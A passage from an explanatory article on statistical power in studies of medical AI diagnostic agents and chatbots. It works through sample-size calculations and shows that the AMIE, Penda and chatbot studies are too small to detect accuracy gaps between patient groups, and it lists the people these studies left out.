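Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With accuracies of 0.90 and 0.85, the bracket is 0.0900 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, and the squared gap is 0.0025. The study therefore needs 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 683 patients per group and 1,366 in all.

Patient groups are rarely equal in size. If the less accurately diagnosed group makes up 10% of patients, the study needs about 4,320 people, including 432 from that group.

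The AMIE study included about 48 White patients and 25 Black patients. If AMIE's list included the right diagnosis for 90% of the White patients, a study of this size could reliably detect a gap only if the figure for Black patients were about 60% or lower. The chatbot study is larger, with 600 answers per group. If half of each group's answers came from women, the study could detect a difference between the sexes of about 11 percentage points for any one chatbot, but probably not a difference of 5 points.

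The Penda trial is the largest of the three, but it has the same problem because treatment failure was so rare. Only 136 of its analyzed patients were over 55, and at a failure rate of 2%, about three of them would have had a treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool's effect differed by age, sex or time of visit, but they designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures overall. Detecting a difference of that size between the effects in men and women would take roughly four times as many patients, because each effect comes from half the sample and the comparison combines the uncertainty of both.

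| Study | Who decided | Groups compared | Some of the people left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Doctor or nurse practitioner | Not sex, age or race in the main results | People whose main language wasn't English, or who had only a phone |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinical officer | Sex, age, time of visit | Emergencies, and people whom researchers couldn't reach for follow-up |
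| Bean and colleagues | Lay user | Sex, in a supplement | People who didn't speak English |

None of these studies compared patients by income or race in its main results, and none tested an agent talking to patients in a language other than English. The people left out are often those an agent seems most likely to fail. People over 60 made more than half of the Boston clinic's urgent care visits, but about half of the AMIE participants were under 50. Supervisors noticed that older patients needed more time because they typed slowly and had long lists of drugs. Requiring a computer probably also kept out some people with low incomes.

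Google's next study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), removed that barrier by running in a mobile app. It compares a minimally prompted chatbot with structured agents that help patients prepare for a visit, so it can test whether the structure helps, but not whether patients are better off with an agent than without one.

Services already in use could provide some of the missing numbers at little cost. Utah's 2,317 requests, if split evenly between two patient groups, would be roughly enough to detect a five-percentage-point gap in the share of renewals the AI completes, for example 26% against 21%. The company would have to record each patient's group and publish the completion rates and the reviewing physicians' disagreements separately for each group.
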